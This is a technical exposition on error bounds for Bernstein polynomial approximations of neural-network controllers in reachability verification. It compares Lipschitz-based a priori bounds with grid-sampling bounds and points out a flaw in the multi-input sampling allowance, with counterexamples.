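Tests on shrinking balls show how close the local bounds come to the true Lipschitz constant. The network had five layers of 128 neurons, and its product of norms was 67. The slope at the centre of the ball was 0.235, and no valid constant can be lower. The small programs gave bounds of 1.61 at radius 0.2, 0.95 at 0.04, 0.30 at 0.008 and 0.235 at 0.0016. The starting boxes in Huang and colleagues' tests fit into balls with radii of roughly 0.02 to 0.14. At radius 0.04, the bound is at most about four times the true constant. The formula variant levelled off near 10, so it is faster but much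 less accurate on small regions.

A ball around a box also covers inputs outside the box, which can raise the Lipschitz constant. The smallest ball around the unit square reaches down to x₂ = −0.21, where the max network's first neuron can be off, so the true constant on the ball is 1.41 again.

Two details in the published formulas can make a Lipschitz constant too low. Xu and Sivaranjani's rule for tanh uses the slope at the endpoint nearer to zero, even when the interval contains zero. For [−1, 2] this gives 0.42, although the slope at zero is 1. Their general definition, the largest slope on the interval, is correct. The second detail is that LipSDP's original version allowed multipliers linking pairs of neurons, in addition to one per neuron. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes counterexamples to this version and avoids them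 by using only one multiplier per neuron.

### Bound propagation

Another family of methods bounds the network's partial derivatives directly. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that these methods become uninformative on large regions, but that on sufficiently small ones an algorithm can compute the local Lipschitz constant to any accuracy in polynomial time. Controller verification works with small boxes, so this weakness matters less there than in most applications.

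Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, use the chain rule to write the derivatives of a ReLU network as a product of its weight matrices, with a factor for each neuron between them. The factor is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Their method first finds the range of each neuron's input on the box, which determines the factor for every neuron that is always on or always off. For each of the others, the factor can be anything from 0 to 1, and the method bounds its effect on the derivative between two straight lines. It then works backwards from the output, combining these lines into bounds on each partial derivative and on the sum of their absolute values.

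Using linear expressions instead of intervals preserves the dependence between the derivatives. On the unit square, the max network's first neuron is on. If the second neuron has the factor d, the partial derivatives are d and 1 − d. Each lies between 0 and 1, so adding their intervals gives only an upper bound of 2 on their sum. Adding the expressions cancels d and gives exactly 1.

This sum is the Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm, which measures the distance between two input vectors by their largest difference in any one coordinate. Shi and colleagues tested three-layer networks with 16 inputs. With 32 neurons per hidden layer, an exact method computed a constant of 12.13 in 16 seconds. Bound propagation gave 12.28 in 7 seconds, and the product of norms was 24.31. With 64 neurons, the exact method had not finished after 1,000 seconds, while bound propagation gave 17.45 in 6 seconds and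 the product was 33.02. With 128 neurons, bound propagation gave 35.66 in 7 seconds and the product was 49.39.

If time remains, the method can split an undecided neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case, bound each, and keep the larger bound. Repeated splitting lowered the 64-neuron bound to 16.30 in 14 seconds and the 128-neuron bound to 28.69 in a minute. Without splitting, the method took 137 seconds on a six-layer image classifier and gave a bound of about 25,000, compared with a product of 87 million.

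These tests don't show whether bound propagation or semidefinite programming is tighter. For the 32-neuron network, Shi and colleagues list LipSDP at 21.49, but they multiplied its 2-norm result by √16 = 4 to convert it to the ∞-norm. They say the converted figures are for reference only.

### Choosing and converting the norm

Huang and colleagues, Xu and Sivaranjani, and LipSDP use the 2-norm, while Shi and colleagues use the ∞-norm. A network can also have one Lipschitz constant per input, M₁ to Mₙ, where Mⱼ bounds how fast the output changes when only xⱼ changes. The table shows how to convert between these constants for a network with one output. If a network has several outputs, each output can have its own constant.

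| Known | Valid in the 2-norm | Valid in the ∞-norm | Valid for input j |
|---|---|---|---|
| L in the 2-norm | L | √n · L | L |
| L in the ∞-norm | L | L | L |
| M₁, …, Mₙ | √(M₁² + … + Mₙ²) | M₁ + … + Mₙ | Mⱼ |

An ∞-norm constant can go straight into Huang and colleagues' formulas, because the largest change in any one input is never more than the Euclidean distance. Converting a Euclidean-norm constant to the ∞-norm multiplies it by √n, which is 2 for a controller with four inputs.

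Bound propagation also yields a Lipschitz constant for each input. It bounds the j-th partial derivative from below and above, and Mⱼ is the larger absolute value of the two bounds. Semidefinite programming can provide these constants too. Xu and Sivaranjani show that keeping only column j of the first weight matrix gives a constant for input j alone.

Separate Lipschitz constants for each input help most when the inputs have different scales. Suppose a controller outputs 10x₁ + 0.1x₂ on a box where x₁ varies by 0.01 and x₂ by 1. With one constant per input, the bound on the output change across the box is 10 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, which is exact. A single 2-norm constant is about 10 and the box's diagonal is about 1, so the bound is about 10, or 50 times the actual maximum change.

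## Bounding the error before any sampling

Once a tool has a Lipschitz constant L for the network, a single formula bounds the error of the Bernstein polynomial on a whole box. If the polynomial has degrees d₁, …, dₙ and the widest side of the box has width W, then network and polynomial differ by at most

ε = (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ) · W.

A tool can compute this a priori bound before it evaluates the network at any grid point. Huang and colleagues take the version for the unit cube from George Lorentz's 1953 book *Bernstein Polynomials* and extend it to other boxes. The bound holds for every function with Lipschitz constant L, including those that are hardest to approximate, so for most controllers it is far above the true error.

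### A proof from coin tosses

Take one input between 0 and 1, and let K be the number of heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The polynomial's value P(x) is the average of f(K/d), so P(x) − f(x) is the average of f(K/d) − f(x). The size of each of these differences is at most L times the distance from K/d to x. Therefore

|P(x) − f(x)| ≤ L · (average of |K/d − x|).

An average distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance. The number of heads has variance dx(1 − x), so the average squared distance from K/d to x is x(1 − x)/d. This gives

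|P(x) − f(x)| ≤ L · √(x(1 − x)/d) ≤ L/(2√d),

where the last step holds because x(1 − x) is at most 1/4. Cui and Pillichshammer (2023), in *Bernstein approximation and beyond*, present this argument and trace it to papers by Kac in 1938 and Mathé in 1999. The middle expression is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, where the polynomial equals the function.

With several inputs there is one coin per input, and the squared distances add up. On the unit cube, the average of their sum is x₁(1 − x₁)/d₁ + … + xₙ(1 − xₙ)/dₙ, which is at most a quarter of 1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ. The error on the cube is therefore at most L/2 times the square root of 1/d₁ + … + 1/dₙ. For a general box, Huang and colleagues rescale the inputs to the cube. A step of length s in the cube becomes a step of at most W·s in the box, so the rescaled network has Lipschitz constant L·W, which replaces L in the bound.

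### Using the width of each side

The rescaling step treats every side as if it were as wide as the widest. Running the same proof in the original coordinates avoids this. If side j has width wⱼ, the average squared distance is at most a quarter of w₁²/d₁ + … + wₙ²/dₙ, and so

ε = (L/2) · √(w₁²/d₁ + … + wₙ²/dₙ).

This is never larger than the first formula and equals it when all sides have the same width. When the degrees are equal, it can be smaller by a factor of up to √n.

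The proof also works with a separate Lipschitz constant Mⱼ for each input. Yadav and Mauroy (2024), in *Approximation of the Koopman operator via Bernstein polynomials*, bound the error by changing one variable at a time and adding up the results. Combined with the coin argument, this gives

ε = ½ · (M₁w₁/√d₁ + … + Mₙwₙ/√dₙ).

The earlier controller, 10x₁ + 0.1x₂, is affine, so its true approximation error is zero. On a box where x₁ varies by 0.01 and x₂ by 1, with degree 3 in each input, the widest-side formula bounds the error by 4.08, the formula with separate widths by 2.89, and the formula with separate Lipschitz constants by 0.058.

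Using separate constants does not always tighten the bound. For the maximum of two inputs, M₁, M₂ and L are all 1, so at degree 1 on the unit square the last formula gives 1 and the other two give 0.71. All three bounds are valid and take almost no computation, so a tool can compute them all and keep the smallest.

### Choosing a degree

Solving the formula for the degree shows how large a grid a given accuracy requires. If all sides have width w and all inputs have the same degree d, an error of at most ε requires

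d ≥ n · (Lw/(2ε))².

Suppose L = 10, the controller has two inputs, each side of the input box is 0.1 long and the target error is 0.01. The formula requires degree 5,000 in each input, which gives about 25 million grid points and a polynomial with as many terms. At degree 3, which ReachNN uses for most networks with two inputs, the error bound is 0.41. A function with this Lipschitz constant can vary by at most 1.41 across the whole box, so the error interval from −0.41 to 0.41 is more than half as wide as the function's largest possible range.

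Judged by the a priori bound alone, a low-degree Bernstein polynomial is hardly better than a constant. If we use the network's value at the centre of the box as a constant approximation, the error is at most L times half the diagonal, because no point of the box is further than half the diagonal from the centre. The formula with separate widths gives the same bound when every degree is 1. Raising every degree to 3 reduces the bound by a factor of only √3, or about 1.73.

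Halving the target error quadruples the required degree. Splitting the box into 2ⁿ smaller ones, with sides half as long, cuts the degree needed on each box to a quarter. Together the small boxes need about 2ⁿ times fewer grid points than the large one, and each polynomial has far fewer terms, but the analysis has to handle each box separately.

If the sides differ in length, the grid has the fewest points when each degree is proportional to the square of its side, dⱼ = n · (Lwⱼ/(2ε))². With L = 10, a target error of ε = 0.01 and sides of 0.1 and 0.02, the degrees are 5,000 and 200, and the grid has about a million points. Equal degrees would have to be 2,600 each, which gives about 6.8 million points.

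Real controllers can require far higher degrees. The network that balances a pendulum on a cart had four inputs, a computed Lipschitz constant of 874.5 and a starting box with sides of 0.05. For an error of 0.01, the a priori bound requires degree 19 million in each input. Retraining lowered the constant to 14.7 and the required degree to 5,403, which is still far too high to use. For the demonstration controller with ReLU and tanh neurons, the bound on the starting box at degree 3 is 0.041L. Huang and colleagues proved their result with an error interval of half-width 0.015, but the formula would give that value on the same box only if L were below 0.37. They describe such bounds as "often over-conservative" and rely on sampling instead.

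### How much the proof gives away

A better proof would not tighten the a priori bound much, because some functions have errors close to it. The function |x − 1/2| on the interval from 0 to 1 is a network with two ReLU neurons and has Lipschitz constant 1. At degree 100, its Bernstein polynomial has an error of 0.0398 at the kink, and the bound is 0.05. Any bound that uses only the Lipschitz constant L and the degree must hold for this function, so at degree 100 it cannot be lower than 0.0398L, about a fifth below the current bound.

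Popoviciu (1935), in *On the approximation of higher order convex functions (I)*, worked out the exact worst-case error for one input, which is L times the largest average distance between K/d and x. For odd d, this distance is C(d − 1, (d − 1)/2)/2ᵈ. At degree 1 it is 0.5, the same as 1/(2√d). At degree 3 it is 0.25, compared with 0.289 for 1/(2√d), so a tool could lower its one-input bound by 13 percent by using Popoviciu's value. At high degrees it approaches 0.399/√d, compared with 0.5/√d.

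The bound is at least as tight with several inputs as with one. Let f be the distance from the centre of the n-dimensional unit cube. At degree 1 the polynomial P uses only the values of f at the corners, which are all √n/2, so P is the constant √n/2. Since f is zero at the centre, the error there is √n/2, which equals the a priori bound. At high degrees the bound exceeds this function's error at the centre by about 13 percent for two inputs and 6 percent for four.

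The constants in the classical literature are larger than 1/2 because they hold for all continuous functions. They multiply the modulus of continuity ω(δ), the most that f can change between two points no more than δ apart. Popoviciu proved that the error is below 1.5 · ω(1/√d), and Lorentz lowered the factor to 1.25 in his book. The smallest factor valid for every continuous function and every degree is about 1.0899, a result of earlier work that Sikkema (1961) continued in *Der Wert einiger Konstanten in der Theorie der Approximation mit Bernstein-Polynomen*. According to *Moduli of Continuity* (Finch, 2004), only degree 6 needs a factor this large.

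For a function with Lipschitz constant L, ω(1/√d) is at most L/√d. At degree 100 with L = 1, the three classical factors give bounds of 0.15, 0.125 and 0.109, all more than twice the 0.05 from the coin argument. The classical bounds are larger because they must also hold for continuous functions that make their whole change over a tiny distance, which a Lipschitz constant rules out.

### Smooth functions and kinks

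The a priori bound is much looser for smooth functions. The average of (K/d)² is x² + x(1 − x)/d, so the Bernstein polynomial of x² is off by exactly x(1 − x)/d. At degree 100 the largest error is 0.0025. The Lipschitz constant of x² on [0, 1] is 2, so the a priori bound is 0.1, or 40 times the true error. At degree 10,000 the bound is 400 times the true error.

The loss comes from the step in the proof that replaces each difference f(K/d) − f(x) by its absolute value. When K/d lands above x the difference usually has one sign, and when K/d lands below x it has the other. In a smooth function the two nearly cancel. Expanding f around x shows what is left:

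f(K/d) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)(K/d − x) + ½ f″(x)(K/d − x)².

The average of K/d − x is zero, so the slope term disappears. The average of (K/d − x)² is x(1 − x)/d, which leaves

P(x) − f(x) ≈ x(1 − x) f″(x)/(2d).

Elizaveta Voronovskaya proved in 1932 that this estimate becomes exact in the limit. For a twice-differentiable function f, d times the error tends to x(1 − x)f″(x)/2 as d grows. The error therefore depends on how much the function curves, regardless of how steep it is. Wherever f″ is not zero, the error shrinks like 1/d, even if the function has more than two derivatives.

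*On the Constant in The Lower Estimate for the Bernstein Operator* (2014) bounds the difference between the true error and Voronovskaya's estimate at every degree d ≥ 2, including low degrees such as 3, where a limit theorem alone gives no error bound. The bound depends on how much f″ varies over distances of 1/√d. If f″ is Lipschitz continuous, the bound shrinks like 1/d^1.5, faster than the estimate.

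A direct bound is simpler for verification. If |f″| is at most C on an interval of width w, the same expansion gives

|P(x) − f(x)| ≤ C·w²/(8d).

For x² at degree 100, this bound is 0.0025, which equals the true error. With several inputs, adding one such term for each input gives a valid bound. Yadav and Mauroy prove a version that requires only a continuous first derivative. For x² at degree 100, their version gives 0.01, which is four times the true error and a tenth of the a priori bound.

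Their experiments show the faster rate in two dimensions. They approximated the motion of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables, over a time step of 0.3. With degree d = 10, 20 and 25 in each variable, the one-step prediction errors were 0.0290, 0.0144 and 0.0115. The products of error and degree are 0.290, 0.288 and 0.288, so the error falls almost exactly like 1/d.

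The factor w² matters even more for controllers, because verification tools work on small boxes. Halving the sides of a box divides the curvature bound by four but the a priori bound by only two. Huang and colleagues measured errors of about 10⁻⁴ on the box with sides of 0.2. The a priori bound for that box at degree 3 is 0.082L, which is about 800 times the measured error if L is 1. A curvature bound would reach 10⁻⁴ if the second derivatives were around 0.03. ReachNN has no such bound, because it assumes only that the network is Lipschitz continuous, and a ReLU network has no second derivative at its kinks.

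The cancellation fails at a kink. The function |x − t| rises on both sides of t, so the difference f(K/d) − f(t) is never negative. *Non-uniform non-asymptotical sharp estimate for the rate of convergence* (2015) quotes a result of Ranko Bojanic that the error at t is √(2t(1 − t)/(πd)), up to a term that shrinks like 1/d. With t = 1/2 and d = 100, the leading term is 0.0399. The error at a kink therefore shrinks like 1/√d, the same rate as the a priori bound. The slope of |x − t| changes by 2 at the kink, and a smaller change in slope gives a proportionally smaller error.

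The error is concentrated near the kink. At x = 0.7, the degree-100 polynomial of |x − 1/2| is off by about 3 × 10⁻⁷, because 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time almost never produce fewer than 50 heads. For a ReLU network with one input, the large errors lie in bands around the kinks, and the width of these bands shrinks like 1/√d as the degree d grows.

The second difference f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h) covers both smooth functions and kinks. It is zero for affine functions, proportional to h² where the function is smooth, and proportional to h at a kink. Adell and Cárdenas-Morales (2024), in *Strong Converse Inequalities for Bernstein Polynomials with Explicit Asymptotic Constants*, describe how the largest second difference, with h up to √(x(1 − x)/d), determines the largest error to within constant factors. The best known factor for an upper bound is 2.5. In earlier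 work, they showed that for functions with a continuous second derivative the factor is close to 1/2, plus a correction that vanishes when f″ is constant.

With the factor 2.5, this bound gives 0.0125 for x² at degree 100, an eighth of the a priori bound. For |x − 1/2| it gives 0.25, five times the a priori bound. To use it, a tool would also have to bound the network's second differences on the box, and a Lipschitz constant limits those only loosely. In *Approximation of discontinuous functions by positive linear operators. A probabilistic approach*, Adell, Garrancho and Martínez-Sánchez (2024) treat functions whose derivative jumps, which include ReLU networks with one input. Their bounds use a local modulus of continuity and are the best possible for the general class of approximation methods they study.

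### The maximum of two inputs

The controller max(x₁, x₂) has a kink along the diagonal of the unit square, so its Bernstein approximation converges at the slow rate. At degree d in each input, the error at the centre is C(2d, d)/(2 · 4ᵈ). With the true Lipschitz constant of 1, the a priori bound is ½√(2/d).

| Degree in each input | Error at the centre | A priori bound | Bound divided by error |
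|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.707 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.137 | 0.354 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.070 | 0.177 | 2.5 |

Each fourfold increase in degree roughly halves the error and exactly halves the bound. The ratio settles at √(2π), about 2.5.

The degree 1 case shows where the factor of 2.8 comes from. At the centre, each of the four corners has weight 1/4. The network outputs 1 at three corners and 0 at the fourth, so its output differs from the central value of 0.5 by +0.5 three times and by −0.5 once. These differences average 0.25, which is the true error. Dropping the signs raises the average to 0.5, and replacing each difference with L times the distance to the corner raises it to 0.707.

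For this function, a loose Lipschitz constant inflates the bound more than a loose proof does. Using the product of the layers' norms, 2.29, as the constant gives a bound of 1.62 at degree 1. That bound is uninformative because the outputs of the network and the polynomial both lie between 0 and 1, so they can never differ by more than 1.

The a priori bound does not depend on the box's position, although the position can determine whether there is any error. For the box with x₁ between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.4, the true error is zero, but the degree-1 bound is 0.283, the same as for a box of that size with the kink running through its middle.

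### Comparison with the best possible polynomial

Another polynomial of the same degree can be much closer to the function than the Bernstein polynomial. *Approximating Lipschitz and continuous functions by polynomials* covers Jackson's theorem, which states that for any function of one input with Lipschitz constant L, the best polynomial of degree d has error at most a fixed multiple of L/d. Bernstein polynomials achieve only a rate of 1/√d on the same class of functions.

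The standard test case is |x| on the interval from −1 to 1. Bernstein showed in 1914 that the error of the best polynomial of degree d, multiplied by d, tends to a limit between 0.278 and 0.286, now called Bernstein's constant. He conjectured that it was 1/(2√π), or about 0.2821, but Varga and Carpenter disproved this in 1987 by computing it as 0.2802. The best error therefore falls like 0.28/d. The error of the Bernstein polynomial falls like 0.80/√d, twice the figure for |x − 1/2| because the interval is twice as wide.

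| Degree | Best polynomial | Bernstein polynomial | A priori bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| 100 | 0.0028 | 0.080 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.000028 | 0.0080 | 0.01 |

To reach an error of 0.01, the best polynomial needs a degree of about 28, and the Bernstein polynomial needs a degree of about 6,400. The gap is smaller at the degrees that ReachNN uses. At degree 3, the best polynomial is x² + 1/8, and its error is a quarter of the Bernstein polynomial's.

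The Bernstein polynomial has a larger error than the best polynomial, but it can be computed from an explicit formula. Finding the best polynomial takes an iterative search, which becomes much harder with several inputs. This advantage alone is not decisive, because with one input there are also explicit formulas for polynomials close to the best, such as interpolation at Chebyshev points, which crowd towards the ends of the interval.

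The stronger argument for Bernstein polynomials is that they preserve the function's shape. A Bernstein polynomial stays within the function's bounds. With one input, its total variation is also no greater than the function's, and it is convex if the function is convex, as Popoviciu proved. By contrast, the best degree-3 polynomial approximation of |x| on [-1, 1] exceeds the function's maximum of 1, reaching 1.125 at both endpoints.

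Errors in the grid values are not amplified either, because each value of the polynomial is a weighted average of them. If every grid value is off by at most η, the polynomial changes by at most η. This bound also covers rounding errors in a controller network's outputs. When Yadav and Mauroy added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to sampled values from the Van der Pol oscillator, the prediction error at degree 10 rose only from 0.0290 to 0.0295.

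Popoviciu also showed that, for a function of one input, the Bernstein polynomial's Lipschitz constant is no larger than the function's. Bounding the error by comparing the network and the polynomial at finitely many points requires a limit on how fast both can change between those points. Most controllers have several inputs, so the limit must cover more than one input.

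## Bounding the error by sampling on a grid

The a priori bound must cover the worst function with a given Lipschitz constant. For their sampling bound, Huang and colleagues compare the actual network with its polynomial at a grid of points and use the Lipschitz constant only to bound the error between those points. A finer grid can bring this bound as close to the true error as the user wants, but it requires more network evaluations.

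### From sample points to the whole box

A grid divides side j of the box, which has width wⱼ, into pⱼ equal parts, giving p₁p₂⋯pₙ cells with side lengths wⱼ/pⱼ. Deriving the error bound then takes three steps.

1. Evaluate the network κ and the polynomial P at the centre of every cell, and let S be the largest difference between them.
2. Compute the diagonal of a cell, D = √((w₁/p₁)² + … + (wₙ/pₙ)²).
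3. Return ε = S + L·D.

To see why ε covers the whole box, take any point x and let c be the centre of its cell. Then

|P(x) − κ(x)| ≤ |P(x) − P(c)| + |P(c) − κ(c)| + |κ(c) − κ(x)|.

The middle term is at most S. The distance from x to c is at most half the diagonal, so the last term is at most L·D/2. If L is also a Lipschitz constant of the polynomial, the first term is also at most L·D/2, and the three terms add up to at most S + L·D. This condition holds for controllers with one input but can fail for those with several, as a later part of this section shows.

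The centres are points of the box, so S can't be larger than the true error, which therefore lies between S and S + L·D. As the cells shrink, D goes to zero and the bound converges to the true error. On any finite grid, the bound exceeds the true error by at most L·D, a guarantee that the a priori bound lacks.

In practice the user chooses the sampling precision τ, the largest acceptable value of L·D, and the tool works out the grid. Huang and colleagues set

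pⱼ = L·wⱼ·√n/τ, rounded up to a whole number.

Each side of a cell is then at most τ/(L√n). The squares of the n sides add up to at most τ²/L², so D is at most τ/L and the allowance L·D is at most τ. The rule makes the cells nearly cubic, which gives the fewest cells for a given diagonal. Huang and colleagues call the sampling adaptive because the grid changes with the size of the box, although the spacing within each box is uniform.

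### How many points the rule requires

In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues trained three ReLU and tanh controllers to imitate the same optimal controller. The plant is the two-variable system from ReachNN's demonstration, and the starting box has sides of 0.1. The networks' computed Lipschitz constants were 9.34, 100 and 390. At a precision of 0.001, the rule requires the following grids for the starting box.

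| Lipschitz constant | Cells per side | Sample points |
|---|---|---|
| 9.34 | 1,321 | 1.7 million |
| 100 | 14,143 | 200 million |
| 390 | 55,155 | 3.0 billion |

ReachNN has to sample again at every control step, on a new box. It proved that the first controller reaches its goal but gave no conclusive result for the other two. For the third, it had covered only five control steps after 13 hours.

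The number of inputs matters even more than the Lipschitz constant. The next table keeps L at 9.34 and all sides at 0.1.

| Inputs | Points at precision 0.01 | Points at precision 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 934 |
| 2 | 17,689 | 1.7 million |
| 3 | 4.3 million | 4.2 billion |
| 4 | 1.2 billion | 12 trillion |

With n inputs, making the precision ten times finer multiplies the number of points by about 10ⁿ. The factor √n in the rule increases the number further, because a cube's diagonal is longer in higher dimensions. For four inputs, this factor multiplies the number of points by (√4)⁴ = 16.

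Even so, a coarse grid gives a much tighter bound than the a priori one. For the two-input controller with L = 9.34 and polynomial degree 3, the a priori bound on the starting box is 0.38. Sampling at 17,689 points gives a bound at most 0.01 above the largest difference found.

### The maximum of two inputs

The polynomial of degree (1, 1) for max(x₁, x₂) is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, and its largest error on the unit square is 0.25, at the centre. With ten cells per side, the cell centres nearest to that point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ are (0.45, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.55). The error at both is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, the largest at any cell centre. The cell diagonal is 0.1414, so with the true Lipschitz constant of 1 the error bound is 0.2475 + 0.1414 = 0.389.

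| Cells per side | Sample points | Largest difference found | Bound with L = 1 | Bound with L = 2.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.2475 | 0.389 | 0.571 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.249975 | 0.264 | 0.282 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.2514 | 0.2532 |

The last column uses the product of the layers' norms, 2.29, instead of the true constant. This looser constant increases only the allowance, which a finer grid can offset. Reducing the allowance to its value at L = 1 takes 2.29² ≈ 5.2 times as many grid points.

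In every row the largest difference found is within about one percent of the true error, and nearly all of the bound's excess over the true error is allowance. The uniform grid also wastes samples, because most of its points lie far from the centre of the square and the error there is well below 0.25. Huang and colleagues' proof starts from the fact that the largest of the cells' separate bounds is valid for the whole box, which remains true when the cells differ in size. A tool could therefore begin with a few large cells and split only those whose bound exceeds a target. For max(x₁, x₂) and a target of 0.2514, a few thousand cells would be enough instead of a million. ReachNN and ReachNN\* both sample uniformly.

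### How close the reported bounds came

Huang and colleagues list the precision and error bound for each controller they tested. Since the allowance is never more than the precision, subtracting the precision from the error bound gives a lower limit on the largest sampled difference. The table shows this limit for the controllers of their first two plants, both of which have two state variables. The last column lists the error bounds for the same controllers from the 2020 paper on ReachNN\*.

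| Plant and network | Precision | Error bound, 2019 | Sampled difference, at least | Error bound, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, ReLU | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.001 |
| First, sigmoid | 0.001 | 0.0077 | 0.0067 | 0.005 |
| First, tanh | 0.005 | 0.0117 | 0.0067 | 0.005 |
| First, ReLU and tanh | 0.01 | 0.0151 | 0.0051 | 0.005 |
| Second, ReLU | 0.01 | 0.0091 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second, sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 | 0.001 |
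| Second, tanh | 0.01 | 0.0194 | 0.0094 | 0.01 |
| Second, ReLU and tanh | 0.001 | 0.0215 | 0.0205 | 0.01 |

For the two ReLU networks, the bound is slightly below the precision. This can happen because rounding up the number of cells makes the allowance slightly smaller than the requested precision. The allowance can therefore account for the entire bound, and the sampled differences were probably close to zero.

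On the second plant's starting box, the ReLU network's measured error was only about 10⁻¹², but the reported bound was 0.0091, about ten billion times larger. The allowance depends only on L and the cell size, so it doesn't shrink when the network and the polynomial coincide. For a ReLU network with no kink in the box, the error is zero, and sampling takes a lot of computation to show this. The interval analysis that precedes the Lipschitz calculation can often show it without sampling. If no neuron's input interval contains zero, the polynomial is exact and the tool can skip the sampling.

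For the sigmoid and tanh networks of the second plant, the measured error was around 10⁻⁴ and the reported bound around 0.02, about 200 times larger. The two figures are probably not comparable, because the error was measured on the starting box and the bound may well come from a later, larger one. Each controller has only one reported bound, although the box changes at every control step. By the arithmetic in the table, the sampled difference behind the sigmoid bound was at least 0.01, a hundred times the error measured on the starting box. If the bound does come from a larger box, it is at most twice the true error on that box. On the starting box, a precision of 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.0101, roughly a hundred times the true error. Getting within a factor of two there would require a precision of 10⁻⁴ and ten thousand times as many points.

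The method worked best on the sigmoid network of the first plant. The true error was at least 0.0067 and the bound was 0.0077, at most 15 percent too high. The main source of uncertainty was the network's polynomial approximation rather than the sampling.

The 2019 and 2020 error columns differ for most of these controllers. In the ReachNN\* paper, Fan and colleagues describe the 2020 column as the error bound of the sampling analysis, but it contains only round numbers, which look more like precision settings. For the first plant's sigmoid network, the listed value of 0.005 is below the smallest possible sampled difference of 0.0067, so it can't be a valid bound for the same polynomial on the same box. The 2019 column is safer to cite. In that table, one network of the fifth plant has a precision of 0.04 and a bound of 0.0039, but the 0.04 is probably a misprint because the plant's other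 three networks have a precision of 0.004.

### A polynomial steeper than its network

The proof of the sampling bound needs a limit on how fast the polynomial changes inside a cell, and Huang and colleagues use the network's own constant L. For one input this is correct. Take two points x < y between 0 and 1 and draw d random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere in that interval. Let K be how many fall below x and K′ how many fall below y. K has the same distribution as the number of heads when a coin that lands heads with probability x is tossed d times, so P(x) is the average of f(K/d). In the same way, P(y) is the average of f(K′/d). K′ is never less than K, and on average K′ − K is d(y − x). Therefore

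|P(y) − P(x)| ≤ L · (average of (K′ − K)/d) = L(y − x),

and the polynomial has Lipschitz constant L.

Huang and colleagues cite *Lipschitz constants for the Bernstein polynomials of a Lipschitz continuous function* (Brown, Elliott and Paget, 1987) for this step. *Bivariate Cheney-Sharma operators on simplex* (2016) describes that proof as elementary and as the most cited work on the question. Its discussion concerns Bernstein polynomials in one variable, on the interval from 0 to 1, whereas the sampling bound applies to any number of inputs.

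With two inputs, the claim is false for the Euclidean norm, because a Bernstein polynomial can have a larger Lipschitz constant than the function it approximates. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has Lipschitz constant 1, and its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each input on the unit square is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Both partial derivatives of this polynomial are 1 at the origin, so its gradient there has length √2 ≈ 1.414.

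This fails with two inputs because the random grid point can jump farther on average than the input moves. Moving from (0, 0) to (t, t) covers a distance of 1.414t. At degree 1, each coordinate of the corresponding grid point either stays at 0 or jumps to 1. For small t, each coordinate jumps with probability t and the two almost never jump together, so the average length of the jump is about 2t. With one input, the average jump always equals the distance moved.

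For the maximum of two inputs, the original bounds hold despite the mistake in the allowance, because they are above the true approximation error of 0.25. They are 0.389, 0.264 and 0.2514 for 10, 100 and 1,000 cells per side. A correct allowance multiplies half the cell diagonal by the sum of the two constants, 1 + 1.414, which raises the bounds to 0.418, 0.267 and 0.2517.

With three inputs, the printed bound itself can be too low. Consider the function on the unit cube

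κ(x) = max(x₁, x₂, ½ − r),

where r is the larger of |x₃ − ½| and (x₁ + x₂ + |x₃ − ½|)/√3. It is continuous and consists of affine pieces, so a ReLU network can represent it exactly. Every piece has a slope of 1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. At the eight corners κ equals max(x₁, x₂), so the polynomial of degree (1, 1, 1) is again x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

The largest error is at (0, 0, ½), where the network outputs 0.5 and the polynomial 0. With ten cells per side, the largest difference at any cell centre is 0.316, for instance at (0.05, 0.05, 0.45). The formula adds the allowance of √3/10 = 0.173 to give 0.489, which is below the true error of 0.5. The worst point lies on an edge of the cube. Between that point and the nearest cell centre, the polynomial rises in two directions while the network falls, so the difference shrinks by more than the allowance.

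The formula can be wrong by only a limited factor. When only one input changes, the one-input proof applies, so the polynomial's slope in each input is at most L. Its overall slope is then at most √n · L, so the correct allowance is at most (1 + √n)/2 times the printed one. This factor is 1.21 for two inputs, 1.37 for three and 1.5 for four. At a precision of 0.01, the printed bound for a controller with four inputs can be too low by at most 0.005.

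Multiplying the allowance by (1 + √n)/2 corrects the theorem. In the three-input example, the bound becomes 0.316 + 0.237 = 0.553. Keeping the same precision then requires 1.5 times as many points for two inputs and five times as many for four.

A second repair uses one Lipschitz constant per input, M₁ to Mₙ, as Yadav and Mauroy do in their a priori bounds. The one-input proof, applied to each input separately, shows that the polynomial has the same constants as the network. Between the centre of a cell and any other point in it, each function changes by at most half of M₁w₁/p₁ + … + Mₙwₙ/pₙ. The difference between the functions therefore changes by at most the whole sum, which makes the sum a valid allowance. For 10x₁ + 0.1x₂ on a box with sides of 0.01 and 1, cut into ten parts each way, the sum is 0.02, while the printed formula gives 1.0. For max(x₁, x₂) with ten cells per side, the sum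 is 0.2, slightly larger than the 0.171 from the first repair.

The tool can also bound the polynomial's slope without using L. In one variable, the derivative of a Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of d(f((k + 1)/d) − f(k/d)), the slopes between neighbouring grid values. In several variables, the slope in input j is therefore at most dⱼ/wⱼ times the largest difference between neighbouring grid values in that direction. The tool already has these values from building the polynomial. When the network is fairly flat and L is a loose bound on its slope, this nearly halves the allowance.

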